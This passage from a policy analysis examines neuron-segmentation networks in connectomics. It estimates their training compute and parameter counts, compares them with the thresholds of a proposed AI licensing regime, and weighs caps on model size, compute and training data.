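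In the simplest form of training, the loss scores each affinity separately. A gap of a few voxels in a membrane then costs almost nothing, although it may be enough to merge two neurons. Funke and colleagues used a loss that measures connections between voxels instead. For every pair of voxels, software considers all the paths between them and rates each path by its weakest affinity. The rating of the best path, A, shows how strongly the network's output connects the pair. The loss is the sum over all pairs of

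(δ − A)²,

where δ is 1 if the two voxels belong to the same cell and 0 if they do not. Suppose two voxels from different cells have two paths between them, with affinities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 on one and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 on the other. The weakest links are 0.2 and 0.5, so A is 0.5 and the pair adds 0.25 to the loss. Training then lowers the affinity of 0.5, which is the one that would let the cells merge.

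### From affinities to neurons

The remaining steps are ordinary algorithms. In Funke and colleagues' version, software averages the affinities at each voxel, marks everything above 0.5 as cell interior, and finds the points deepest inside it. A watershed algorithm grows a region outward from each point until the regions meet, as water rising in neighbouring valleys meets at the ridges. Later steps can only join these fragments, called supervoxels, so each should be small enough to lie within a single cell.

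Agglomeration ranks the contacts between fragments and merges the best-connected pair first. Lee, Zung and colleagues (2017), in *Superhuman Accuracy on the SNEMI3D Connectomics Challenge*, scored each contact by the mean of all the affinities across it. Take three fragments and a merging threshold of 0.5:

- A and B touch at four places, with affinities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.25. The mean is 0.70.
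- A and C touch at two places, with 0.6 and 0.5. The mean is 0.55.
- B and C touch at five places, with 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The mean is 0.30.

The software merges A and B first. Fragment C now touches the combined fragment at seven places, and the mean of those affinities is 2.6 / 7 = 0.37, so C stays separate. If the software had compared A and C on their own, it would have merged them. The single value of 0.9 between B and C is probably noise, and averaging keeps it from causing a merge error.

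At a threshold of 0.35, C would have joined the others. Laboratories tune the threshold on a small labelled volume to balance splits against merges. Changing it requires no training, so a licence that regulates training would not restrict it.

Lee and colleagues found that averaging often fails where a cell touches itself, for example where a dendritic spine (a small knob that receives synapses) bends back against the branch it grew from. The contact includes real membrane as well as the true connection, which probably lowers the mean. Still, they found it surprisingly hard to do much better with a trained scoring function.

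### Auxiliary targets and local shape descriptors

Laboratories often train boundary-predicting networks on additional targets that they don't use afterwards. Lee and colleagues' network predicted twelve affinities for each voxel, three with its immediate neighbours and nine with voxels up to 27 places away, but the segmentation used only the first three. Predicting the distant affinities made the network use more context, which improved the accuracy of its nearby predictions.

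Sheridan, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation*, applied the same idea to the shape of the cell. They reasoned that a network can do well in training by examining only a few voxels around each possible membrane, and then fail where the membrane is faint. Their network also has to describe the part of the cell that lies within a ball around each voxel, using ten numbers:

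- one for the size of that part
- three for the offset from the voxel to its centre of mass
- six for the covariance of its coordinates, which shows how stretched it is and in which direction.

In a fibre that runs along x, the coordinates vary widely in x and little in y and z. The centre of mass of this fibre lies to the left of a voxel just inside its right-hand wall, while that of the next fibre lies to the right of a voxel just across the membrane. The offset therefore reverses at the membrane, even where the stain is faint.

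The simplest version is a single U-Net that predicts affinities and descriptors together. The most accurate version used two networks in sequence, with the second computing affinities from the first one's descriptors and the original image. Sheridan and colleagues also tried a sequence in which the first network supplied affinities instead of descriptors. This sequence was hardly better than one network alone, so the benefit seems to come from the descriptors and not from the extra network.

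The single-network version needs its descriptors only during training. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* reports using this version without saving the descriptors. A licence that permitted only affinities as outputs would accidentally forbid the method, because the network has thirteen outputs per voxel during training, even though only the three affinities are used afterwards.

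### Parameter counts and built-in limits

According to *AxonEM Dataset* (2021), the default flood-filling network has nine modules, each with two convolutional layers. If each layer has 32 feature maps, a typical layer has 27 × 32 × 32 = 27,648 weights, and the whole network has about 470,000 parameters.

Boundary-predicting networks vary much more. Jiang and colleagues trained ten of them on the same small volumes of fly brain and tested them on separate slices. The table lists six, including Lee and colleagues' 2017 U-Net and MALA, a U-Net by Funke and colleagues. A lower Rand error, explained below, is better.

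| Network | Architecture | Parameters | Rand error |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net from 2017 | Convolutional | 1.6 million | 0.176 |
| U-Net with shape descriptors | Convolutional | 1.6 million | 0.217 |
| NeuroMamba | Convolutional and Mamba | 2.1 million | 0.137 |
| SwinUNETR | Transformer and convolutional | 62.0 million | 0.224 |
| MALA | Convolutional | 84.0 million | 0.179 |
| UNETR | Transformer and convolutional | 115.2 million | 0.314 |

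Transformers and Mamba are architectures that relate distant parts of the input to one another, and both became known through language models. The largest network in the table did worst, and the best has fewer than 2 per cent as many parameters. However, the comparison puts the transformers at a disadvantage. Jiang and colleagues point out that transformers usually need extensive training on large datasets first, and the training volumes here were only 60 slices deep. The results show that a small network can do well with few labels, but they don't show how well a large network would do with many labels.

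The next table describes the standard form of each design.

| | Flood-filling network | Affinity U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Micrograph and current mask | Micrograph |
| Output | One mask value per voxel, for one cell | Three affinities per voxel, sometimes with auxiliary targets |
| Parameters | About 0.5 million | 1.5 million to 84 million |
| Cannot do by construction | Trace two cells in one pass; choose its own path; remember anything except through the mask | Assign voxels to whole neurons; link voxels that are not neighbours; remember anything from one block to the next |

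Neither network has an output that could name a cell type, write text or issue a command. Some other limits come from the surrounding software and could change. Januszewski and colleagues suggested replacing the fixed movement rule with a learned policy, possibly trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), to spend less time on easy stretches. Such a network would still only trace neurons, but it would choose its own moves. Any licence that depends on the fixed rule should therefore require it.

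### How researchers measure accuracy

Rand error is based on pairs of voxels. Precision is the share of pairs in the same segment that belong to the same cell, and recall is the share of pairs in the same cell that the segmentation puts in the same segment. The error is 1 minus the harmonic mean of the two. If a volume contains two cells of 100 voxels each and the software merges them, the error is about 0.33. If it merges a cell of 100 voxels with a two-voxel twig from another cell, the error is only about 0.02, even though the twig might carry a synapse from a different circuit.

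Variation of information measures splits and merges separately and adds them. The split part is the uncertainty about which segment a voxel is in once its true cell is known, and the merge part is the uncertainty about its true cell once its segment is known. Cutting a single cell into two equal halves scores 1 bit for splits and 0 for merges.

Expected run length is easier to relate to biology. *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (Jain and Januszewski, 2018) describes it as the distance one can trace from a random point in a random neuron before reaching a mistake. If a split divides a 100-micrometre neurite into pieces of 90 and 10 micrometres, a random point has a 90 per cent chance of being on the longer piece, so the expected run length is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82 micrometres. If the neurite is merged with another, its run length counts as zero.

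Sheridan and colleagues criticise this last rule because merging a tiny fragment with a large neuron removes the large neuron's entire score, even though a proofreader may need no more time to fix that merge than to separate two fragments. They proposed counting the cuts and joins a proofreader would have to make, and found that this count mostly ranked methods in the same order as variation of information. But the count takes so much computing that they could apply it only to their smallest zebra finch volumes.

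### The results of 2017 and 2018

One older result that still shapes the field's reputation comes from SNEMI3D, a public contest to segment a block of mouse cortex of 1024 × 1024 × 100 voxels, or about 110 cubic micrometres. In 2017 Lee and colleagues became the first to beat the organisers' estimate of human accuracy, a Rand error of 0.060. Their error was 0.026 when they averaged predictions over 16 rotated and reflected copies of the images, and 0.033 with one copy and mean-affinity agglomeration.

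Lee and colleagues warned against concluding that software had solved the problem, because an expert with a 3D view of the segments could still easily find mistakes, and human accuracy depends heavily on the person and the tools. They considered the contest obsolete. *Cross-Classification Clustering* (2018) adds that the catastrophic errors that occur at large scale may not appear in small test volumes, and that Rand error and variation of information capture too little of the shape of neurons and the connections between them.

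Flood-filling networks had their best-known success on zebra finch tissue. In the first test, in 2016, they reconstructed 98.5 per cent of the hand-traced path correctly, compared with 96.3 per cent for the best boundary-predicting pipeline, and made no merge errors. But the test covered only about a millimetre of neurite, and Januszewski and colleagues reported the checkpoint that scored best on that same test. *High-precision automated reconstruction of neurons with flood-filling networks* (2018) reports a later test on 97 millimetres of neurite, in which the mean error-free path was 1.1 millimetres and the networks made four merge errors. The abstract describes this as ten times better than earlier methods on the same images, but with substantially more computation.

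That figure does not transfer to other evaluations. Sheridan and colleagues scored a flood-filling segmentation of the same tissue against 97 millimetres of hand-traced neurons and measured an expected run length of 16.7 micrometres. They had cropped the volume slightly, which cuts neurons short, but this seems unlikely to explain a 66-fold difference. An applicant who promises a certain run length should also have to specify the test volume, the hand-traced neurons and the scoring code.

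The same evaluation gives the fairest comparison of the two designs because it tested both in the same way. The two-network version with shape descriptors had a variation of information of 2.239, practically the same as flood-filling's 2.256. Flood-filling made fewer merge errors, and its run length was about a quarter longer than the other method's 13.5 micrometres, but it needed roughly a hundred times as much computing. Sheridan and colleagues estimated that a flood-filling network running on 1,000 graphics processors would take 226 years to segment a whole mouse brain.

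The researchers who compared the methods had not run the flood-filling network themselves, because they lacked the computing power and expertise. They scored a finished segmentation and did not know how much its makers had tuned it for the test images. The ranking of methods also changed with the size of the test volume, so if a licence required the most accurate design, there would be no reliable way to identify it.

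### What laboratories use now

Much of the field has since moved to boundary prediction with shape descriptors. *Catena* (Mohinta, Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software suite that uses this method. A U-Net predicts affinities and descriptors together, a watershed produces supervoxels, and a program called Waterz agglomerates them. The suite reports variation of information, Rand error and expected run length side by side.

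Flood-filling is still used where computing is plentiful, as it was for the male fly. Accuracy depends strongly on the tissue and the type of neuron. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* reports an average of 108 micrometres between errors along the longer axons of pyramidal cells, in a mouse hippocampus segmentation of 4 trillion voxels. That is about nine errors per millimetre of axon for proofreaders to find.

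Catena also comes with trained parameters, so a laboratory can use its networks directly or adapt them to new images. Besides segmentation, the suite has modules that find synapses, mitochondria and microtubules (thin tubes that run along neurites) or predict which chemical a synapse releases. A licence would have to list the outputs of these modules separately. The synapse detector, for example, gives each voxel on the receiving side of a synapse an arrow that points to the sending side.

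## Limiting model size and training compute

A network's parameter count reveals little about how much computing its training took, because a convolutional network uses each parameter again at every voxel. A licence applicant therefore has to estimate training FLOP separately. One method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice, and 30 per cent is a common guess. The other method starts from the network:

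training FLOP = FLOP per patch × patches seen × 3

A patch is the block of image that the network processes at once. The factor of 3 accounts for the forward pass, which produces the output, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

### Estimate for a flood-filling network

*Scaling Distributed Training of Flood-Filling Networks on HPC Infrastructure for Brain Mapping* (2019) gives enough detail to try both methods. Dong, Keçeli and colleagues trained their network on images of fly tissue using Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory with one 64-core Intel processor per node. The network used a box of 33 × 33 × 33 voxels and had 12 modules of two convolutional layers, with 32 feature maps per layer, which makes about 640,000 parameters.

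The patch method goes as follows:

- A layer has 27,648 weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition at each of the 35,937 voxels. That is 2.0 × 10^9 FLOP.
- Twenty-four layers take 4.8 × 10^10 FLOP, and the backward pass raises this to 1.43 × 10^11 per box.
- One run had 8,317 steps on 1,024 nodes, with 8 boxes per node at each step, or 68 million boxes.
- The total is 9.7 × 10^18 FLOP.

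If the run used 32-bit arithmetic, the usual setting for this software, each operation would probably count twice under the MIRI draft. The run would then total 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the Monitored Threshold.

A shorter run is more instructive for the hardware method. Dong and colleagues reached about 95 per cent accuracy in roughly four hours on 1,024 nodes, this time with one box per node at each step. Each node's processor has a peak of about 5.3 × 10^12 FLOP per second at 32 bits, so assuming 30 per cent utilisation gives 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for the run. In a scaling test, however, 2,048 nodes together processed only 1,008 boxes a second, or about one box per node every two seconds, which is 1.3 per cent of peak. At that rate the four-hour run took about 10^18 FLOP, so the estimate based on 30 per cent utilisation is more than twenty times too high.

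The guess has some support. A single node running at least 16 processes handled 10 to 12 boxes a second, which is close to 30 per cent. With only one box on each node, most of the processor was idle. The researchers accepted this to finish sooner, and found that small batches needed fewer boxes to reach a given accuracy. A laboratory near a FLOP limit could therefore save operations by training more slowly.

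A regulator who only wants to know whether a run could have crossed a threshold can assume 100 per cent utilisation. Januszewski and colleagues trained the original flood-filling network on 32 Nvidia K40 chips, each with a peak of about 4.3 × 10^12 FLOP per second at 32-bit precision. Running at peak speed for a full year, the chips would have performed 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 8.7 × 10^21 with each operation counted twice, so they could not have reached 10^22 FLOP in that time.

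### Estimate for a U-Net

Structural Neurobiology Lab's *BANIS* (2024) is a free affinity-predicting program from a group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence. Its small version uses the smallest network from *MedNeXt* (2023), a family of U-Nets designed for medical scans. This network has 5.6 million parameters and needs 1.3 × 10^11 operations for the forward pass on a patch of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels. The standard run has 50,000 steps of 8 patches, or 400,000 patches, so training takes

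1.3 × 10^11 × 400,000 × 3 = 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP.

Programs that count operations often treat a multiplication and the addition after it as one. If the published figure follows this convention, the total doubles to 3.1 × 10^17. The large version of BANIS has 63 million parameters and needs 5.64 × 10^11 operations per patch, so the same schedule takes between 6.8 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^18 operations, depending on the convention.

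The hardware method again gives a much higher estimate. The group tested BANIS on single Nvidia A40 cards, which have a peak of about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16 bits. If a card matched the speed reported in *MedNeXt*, 500 patches in 117 seconds, the run would last 26 hours. At 30 per cent utilisation, it would use 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, at least 13 times the patch estimate. An application should therefore include the patch calculation, with the hardware figure as a check.

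The two designs also show why a parameter cap can't replace a compute cap. The flood-filling network has about a ninth as many parameters as the small U-Net, yet its longer training run took at least 30 times as much compute.

### Comparison with other models

Meta trained the original Segment Anything on 256 Nvidia A100 chips for 68 hours. At 30 per cent utilisation, this is 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP, though the total could be several times lower if the chips spent much of their time waiting. This estimate excludes the earlier training of the image encoder that Meta started from. DINOv3, Meta's 2025 general vision model, learned from unlabelled images. Its largest version took about 61,000 H100 chip-hours, or 7 × 10^22 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 2 × 10^23 at the chips' peak 16-bit speed.

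Some biology models are larger still. EvolutionaryScale reported using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, which generates proteins. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per parameter for each letter, so the total for Evo 2 is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. For the openly released OpenAI language model in the last row of the table, the figure is the estimate that Scher and colleagues quote.

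| Model or threshold | Parameters | Training FLOP | Multiple of Monitored Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small U-Net (BANIS) | 5.6 million | 1.6 to 3.1 × 10^17 | 0.00002 to 0.00003 |
| Large U-Net (BANIS) | 63 million | 0.7 to 1.4 × 10^18 | About 0.0001 |
| Flood-filling network on Theta | 0.64 million | 1.9 × 10^19, counting 32-bit operations twice | 0.002 |
| Segment Anything | About 640 million | Roughly 6 × 10^21, possibly much less | 0.6 or less |
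| **Monitored Threshold** | | 10^22 | 1 |
| DINOv3, largest version | 6.7 billion | 0.7 to 2 × 10^23 | 7 to 20 |
| **Strict Threshold** | | 10^24 | 100 |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 110 |
| Evo 2, largest version | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 220 |
| gpt-oss-120B | About 120 billion | 5 × 10^24 | 500 |

Both biology models exceed the Strict Threshold. The numbers at the top of the table are small because of the way laboratories segment neurons, and they don't show that biology in general uses little compute. A licence for "biological research" without a compute cap would therefore allow models on the scale of a large language model.

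### Counting rules that can go wrong

The MIRI draft gives no discount for low precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may let a laboratory finish sooner but doesn't change its count. Mixed precision is harder to classify because the draft has no rule for it. *NISB / BANIS*, a tutorial for a longer BANIS run of 200,000 steps, uses 16 bits for most of the arithmetic and 32 for some of it. Counting every operation twice would be safe and, at this scale, would have no downside for the laboratory.

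Misreading chip data sheets causes larger mistakes. Nvidia lists the A40 at about 37 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 150 trillion for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, and 299 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic that skips zeros in a fixed pattern. Using the wrong figure can cause an error of a factor of eight. The draft defines its unit of chip capacity by the H100's 16-bit speed without zero-skipping, which is 990 trillion operations per second. A licence should specify the equivalent figure for other chips.

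Trial runs with different settings, known as a hyperparameter search, also count towards a laboratory's total. For example, Dong and colleagues compared many combinations of learning rate and number of nodes before choosing their settings. A search would need more than 500 flood-filling runs of 8,317 steps each to reach 10^22 FLOP. Training the small U-Net five times on each of nine test datasets would take only about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Searches therefore matter little at the present threshold, but they could easily exceed a cap set just above the compute needed for one run.

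The opposite error is to split one training effort into many runs. This happens innocently on shared computers, where jobs have a time limit, and BANIS can resubmit such jobs automatically. The draft applies its thresholds to each run and has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same network. A licence should therefore count the total compute used to train each network, from the first random parameters to the finished file, however many jobs that took.

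The same rule should apply to retraining. No segmentation laboratory is likely to come near the draft's post-training cap, but that cap counts only the new run. If a laboratory spent 10^18 FLOP adapting the largest DINOv3 to electron micrographs, it would report 10^18, although the finished network would have taken around 10^23 in total to train. A licence can close this gap by requiring the applicant to include the FLOP used to train any parameters it starts from.

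A laboratory may also train a second network to produce training images for the segmentation network. *Diffusion Model-Based Data Augmentation for Enhanced Neuron Segmentation* (2026) describes using an image generator to supplement labelled volumes of mouse cortex. The generator takes compute to train and is a more general kind of model than the segmentation network, so it should need its own entry in the application.

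### Whether larger networks or more labels reduce errors

A cap on model size would hamper connectomics if larger networks made far fewer segmentation errors. Few researchers have properly tested whether they do, because experts produce too little ground truth to train a large network well.

In 2024 the Structural Neurobiology Lab released NISB, the Neuron Instance Segmentation Benchmark, to remove that obstacle. The lab first generated random branching shapes to serve as neurons, then used diffusion models to create matching electron-microscope images, so the labels are exact. Each cube of image data is 27 micrometres on a side, contains about 400 neurons and cost less than $200 to make.

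The benchmark directly tests how the amount of labelled data affects performance. The researchers trained the small U-Net on either 5 or 100 cubes and scored the results by normalised expected run length, which is the expected run length as a percentage of a perfect score. They also varied the difficulty of the images.

| Images | Training cubes | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 24.4 ± 1.1 |
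| Standard | 100 | 24.0 ± 1.3 |
| Very clear membranes | 5 | 33.7 ± 7.3 |
| Membranes often invisible | 5 | 1.5 ± 0.1 |
| Thick fibres that never touch | 5 | 95.4 ± 0.6 |
| Thin fibres that touch | 5 | 1.2 ± 0.1 |

Using twenty times as many labels made almost no difference to the number of errors. The merge error rate was the same, at 0.037 per cubic micrometre, and the split error rate was nearly the same. The tissue and image quality mattered far more.

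Labels may still be useful to a laboratory that has few of them. The comparison covers only large amounts of labelled data, far more than most laboratories have. Five cubes hold about 61 billion labelled voxels, more than 400 times as many as Januszewski and colleagues had for the original flood-filling network.

A larger network or a longer run might have learned more from the extra cubes. If the runs followed the standard BANIS schedule, each processed about 840 billion voxels, counting repeats. That is enough to cover each voxel in the five cubes 14 times, but only about two-thirds of the voxels in the hundred cubes. The leaderboard has no result for the large version of BANIS, so the benchmark shows the effect of extra data on one small network, but not whether a larger one would benefit more.

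The limited evidence on size suggests that larger models bring small gains at best. Januszewski and colleagues varied the depth of the flood-filling network and found that accuracy fell with fewer than 17 layers but did not improve with more. The threshold is 17 because that is about the fewest layers that let information from the edge of the network's field of view reach its centre. A larger field of view would need more layers, so the result holds only for the size they used.

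Small networks also did better in the comparison of ten boundary-predicting networks described earlier, but the networks in that comparison were trained on few labels. *NeuroSeg Meets DINOv3* (2026) tests a network with 28 million parameters and a MedNeXt with 62 million on four sets of neuron images. The larger network scored half a percentage point higher on the fly images and 0.9 to 3 points lower on the other three sets. The two networks differ in design as well as size, and the images appear to come from light microscopes, so this is weak evidence about electron microscopy.

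A segmentation model's method can matter more than its size. *j0126 affinity model (supervised, from scratch)* reports that, on the strictest setting for a zebra finch volume, the affinity network had a normalised expected run length of 0.268, against 0.526 for a flood-filling segmentation, even though flood-filling networks are among the smallest in the field. Adding an automatic correction step based on cell nuclei raised the affinity network's score to 0.287, and a limit on the size of the segmentation network would not affect that gain.

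The missing experiment is to train the large version of BANIS five times on the hundred cubes. This would take at most 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than the longer flood-filling run on Theta used. A longer training schedule would take a few times more. A regulator who intends to impose a tight parameter cap should ask for this experiment first, since the cap might otherwise prevent it.

### Choosing the limits

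The easiest option is to rely on the Monitored Threshold and add nothing. The BANIS and flood-filling networks in the table fall below it by a factor of at least 500, so nobody has to file a form for them. The threshold would cover an attempt to train something like the largest DINOv3. It would not cover many smaller training runs, including that of a language model with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion word fragments, which takes about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, however, anyone may train such a model without a licence. Scher and colleagues consider models at the 10^22 FLOP scale to have been innocuous so far, but warn that better algorithms could change this.

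The main weakness of relying on the general threshold is that regulators might lower it as algorithms improve. If they lowered it in step with those improvements, it could fall to about 4 × 10^19 in five years, as calculated earlier. Training a small U-Net would stay well below that, but a laboratory could do only two flood-filling runs like the longer one on Theta, so a search with three settings would need approval. A segmentation licence with its own fixed allowance would protect such work if the general threshold fell.

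If the allowance were 10^20 FLOP, a laboratory could do five of those flood-filling runs or more than 300 small U-Net runs. The limit would rule out training anything like DINOv3 from scratch, and probably Segment Anything too. It would also stop some legitimate work. If a laboratory doubled each side of the flood-filling box, the network would process eight times as many voxels and need about twice as many layers, so one run would take roughly 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

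A cap of 10^21 FLOP for each network, including searches, retraining and the training of any inherited parameters, seems a better choice. It leaves room for about three runs of that enlarged network or fifty of the present one, and is a tenth of the Monitored Threshold. It would not prevent research into more efficient AI, since many important innovations needed no more compute than this. Enforcement would depend on the laboratory's records, because chip monitoring could not enforce the cap. A single H100 at 30 per cent utilisation reaches 10^21 FLOP in about 39 days, and the draft requires monitoring only for clusters with more capacity than 16 H100s.

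A parameter cap is easier to check, because an inspector can count the parameters in a saved file. A limit of 100 million parameters would allow both versions of BANIS and every convolutional network discussed so far, but would exclude the standard Segment Anything and the largest DINOv3. It would also exclude a large model that a laboratory had downloaded and barely retrained. A compute cap would miss such a model unless it included the FLOP used in the original training.

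A cap of 100 million parameters would still allow distilled models, which are small networks trained to imitate large ones. Meta has released distilled versions of DINOv3 with as few as 21 million parameters, and they keep much of the large model's ability to interpret everyday images. Lowering the cap to 10 million would exclude these, along with the large BANIS and the 84-million-parameter U-Net that did no better than a tiny one in the ten-network comparison. The evidence so far suggests that laboratories would lose little accuracy, but it comes mostly from networks trained with few labels. Until someone runs the size experiment, limits of 100 million parameters and 10^21 FLOP are more defensible, provided the parameter limit applies to the combined total of all networks in a pipeline. Otherwise a laboratory could divide a large model into several files, each under the limit.

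## Limiting the training data

A laboratory could stay within limits on size and compute and still train its network on photographs or text. A data rule would prevent this. The simplest version would require a segmentation network to be "trained only on electron-microscopy data", a condition that none of the halt proposals contains. Although all four of the large reconstructions described earlier used electron microscopes, this rule would exclude several kinds of training that laboratories already use. It would also allow some that a regulator might not expect.

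### Why data limit generality

A network's parameters normally start as random numbers and change only in response to the training examples, so its abilities must come from those examples, their labels or the design of the software. Electron micrographs of brain tissue show membranes, organelles and stain. A network trained from random parameters on only these images has no way to learn language, code or facts about the world, however many parameters it has.

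According to *Robust neural circuit reconstruction from serial electron microscopy with convolutional recurrent networks* (2018), the leading U-Net and flood-filling networks of the time worked on unseen parts of the volume their training images came from, but failed on other volumes. Laboratories had to fine-tune them (train them further) on labels from each new tissue.

This argument covers only the finished network. The same code would learn something else from other images, so a data rule can't replace a rule about new methods. A network trained on tissue might also find outlines in other kinds of picture, and only a test would show whether it does. Electron-microscopy data may not show tissue at all, since engineers use electron microscopes to inspect microchips and someone could image a printed page. The rule should therefore specify the specimen as well as the instrument.

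The argument also fails if the network does not start from random parameters.

### Starting from a general vision model

Training from random parameters takes many expert labels, so some groups adapt a general vision model instead. These models differ in their training data. *SAMCell* describes Segment Anything's training images as everyday scenes, such as food in a supermarket or people at a sporting event. Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann (2026) report in *Are Vision Foundation Models Foundational for Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation?* that DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from web images alone, whereas OpenCLIP learned to match about two billion web images to their captions.

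Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann adapted DINOv2, DINOv3 and OpenCLIP to find mitochondria in two small sets of electron micrographs, one of mouse hippocampus and one of a fly larva's nerve cord. In one version they froze the general model and trained only a small network on top of it. In another they also used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the frozen model. They scored the results by intersection over union, the area where predicted and true mitochondria overlap divided by the total area they cover. On the mouse images, DINOv3 scored 0.717 frozen and 0.838 with LoRA, while OpenCLIP scored 0.568 and 0.624. The best U-Nets trained directly on the mouse images scored higher. Larger and smaller versions of the general models gave similar results.

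Mitochondria are compact and mostly separate, so they suit these models better than neurons do. Without adaptation, general models fail badly on neurons. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (*SegNeuron*) tested Segment Anything on three datasets and measured a variation of information between 4.7 and 5.5. Their own network, trained only on electron micrographs, scored 0.8 to 1.0. A version of Segment Anything adapted to microscope images did about as badly as the original, at 4.4 to 5.8.

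For segmenting neurites, training on the right task evidently matters more than exposure to electron micrographs. In *Segment Anything for Microscopy*, Archit, Freckmann and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on photographs and adapted it to electron microscopy by training it on mitochondria and nuclei. They report that the adapted model helps little with neurites or makes the results worse, because it tends to outline organelles instead of the cell around them. A separate version that they trained on neurites did clearly better. For a new neurite project, they suggest starting from the original model rather than the adapted one.

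*FGNet* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the best results for an adapted general model. Its network passes images of each block of tissue through the image encoder of SAM 2, the successor to Segment Anything. The encoder shrinks the images and loses fine detail, so a small second network processes the original micrographs, weighting regions according to the encoder's output. The full network predicts affinities, which the usual watershed and agglomeration steps turn into neurons. Li and colleagues trained it on 80 sections of mouse cortex and tested it on 100 others. The table gives the variation of information (lower is better). CAD is the best method in their comparison that learned only from electron micrographs.

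| Network | Images behind its starting parameters | Splits | Merges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGNet, SAM 2 fine-tuned | Everyday images | 0.614 | 0.183 | 0.797 |
| CAD | None | 0.533 | 0.351 | 0.884 |
| FGNet, SAM 2 frozen | Everyday images | 0.647 | 0.263 | 0.910 |
| SegNeuron | Electron micrographs | 0.698 | 0.245 | 0.943 |
| FGNet without SAM 2 | None | 0.682 | 0.426 | 1.108 |
| SAM 2 fine-tuned, without the second network | Everyday images | 1.176 | 0.179 | 1.355 |

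Fine-tuned FGNet beat CAD by 10 per cent. The paper's text gives 12.5 per cent, which does not match its scores. The merge part of the score fell by nearly half, which outweighed a rise in the split part. On another mouse volume and three fly volumes, FGNet had a smaller lead of 0.7 to 4.7 per cent. With SAM 2 frozen, FGNet did worse than CAD on all five volumes.

The photographs may not have caused the improvement. Removing SAM 2 raised the error to 1.108, but it also made the network much smaller. Li and colleagues did not train the same encoder from random parameters, which would have separated the effect of the photographs from that of network size. They also had only about 84 million labelled voxels, and pretrained parameters probably help most when labels are scarce.

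An adapted model may keep much of what the general model learned. If a laboratory freezes the general model, the licensed network contains all of it, and anyone with the file can extract it and use it on photographs. LoRA also leaves the original parameters intact, so deleting the added matrices restores the original model. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, but Li and colleagues tested their network only on tissue, so nobody knows how much of its ability with everyday images survived. The same applies to proofreading tools such as the one in *Probe-EM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is built on a fine-tuned SAM 2.

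How much this matters depends on which model the initial parameters come from. SAM 2 and DINOv3 add information about how everyday objects look, and OpenCLIP adds associations between images and words. If a laboratory started from the parameters of a chatbot that can read images, it would also bring in language and code, and the argument based on limited training data would no longer apply.

### Unlabelled images and synthetic neurons

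SegNeuron is an example of what a laboratory can build without training on photographs. Zhang and colleagues gathered 16 electron-microscopy datasets from humans, rodents, arthropods, fish and birds. The datasets contain 22 billion voxels, 3 billion of them labeled. The team used three of the datasets only for testing.

The first stage of training is self-supervised and needs no labels. Software replaces random patches of an image with noise of similar brightness, and the network learns to restore the missing tissue. In the second stage, the network learns to predict affinities from the labelled volumes. Software mixes the textures of different datasets during this stage so that the network cannot rely on the appearance of any one dataset.

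The self-supervised stage reduced the variation of information on the three unseen datasets by 5 to 9 per cent, compared with starting from random parameters. After fine-tuning on labels from each new dataset, SegNeuron also did better than the specialist networks it was compared with, so it can replace a general vision model as a starting point. However, it scored worse than CAD on mouse cortex in the table above, which shows that this kind of preparation does not always lead to better results.

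SegNeuron would meet the size and compute limits suggested earlier. It has 40 million parameters, and the published figures imply that 400,000 training steps take between 5 × 10^18 and 9 × 10^18 FLOP. It would also meet a rule restricting training data to electron-microscopy images, but a rule allowing only labelled volumes would exclude 19 billion of its 22 billion training voxels.

Synthetic images are harder to classify. No microscope produced the images in NISB, the synthetic benchmark described earlier, so a literal reading of the data rule would forbid a laboratory from training on them. That ban would serve no purpose if the generator learned only from electron micrographs, because its images would contain nothing the rule aims to keep out. But a generator can draw on a general model. Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann cite earlier work that used OpenCLIP to guide a generator of microscope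 images. A licence should therefore allow synthetic images only if their generator meets the data rule.

### Visible light and X-rays

A rule limiting training data to electron microscopy would harm expansion microscopy most. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Google, describes the leading example, LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics). The method swells brain tissue about 16-fold in each direction and stains its proteins with a fluorescent dye. A standard light microscope can then resolve details of about 280 nanometres in the swollen sample, or about 20 nanometres in the original tissue. The microscope imaged roughly a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in six and a half hours.

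The team segmented these images with flood-filling networks and checked the result against 99 hand-traced neurites from mouse hippocampus. The first segmentation had 413 split errors and no merge errors. Agglomeration reduced the splits to 31 and raised the share of correctly traced links from 80.1 to 92.8 per cent. Proofreading raised that share to 95.6 per cent. The LICONN team considers the automated accuracy comparable to the best results from electron microscopy.

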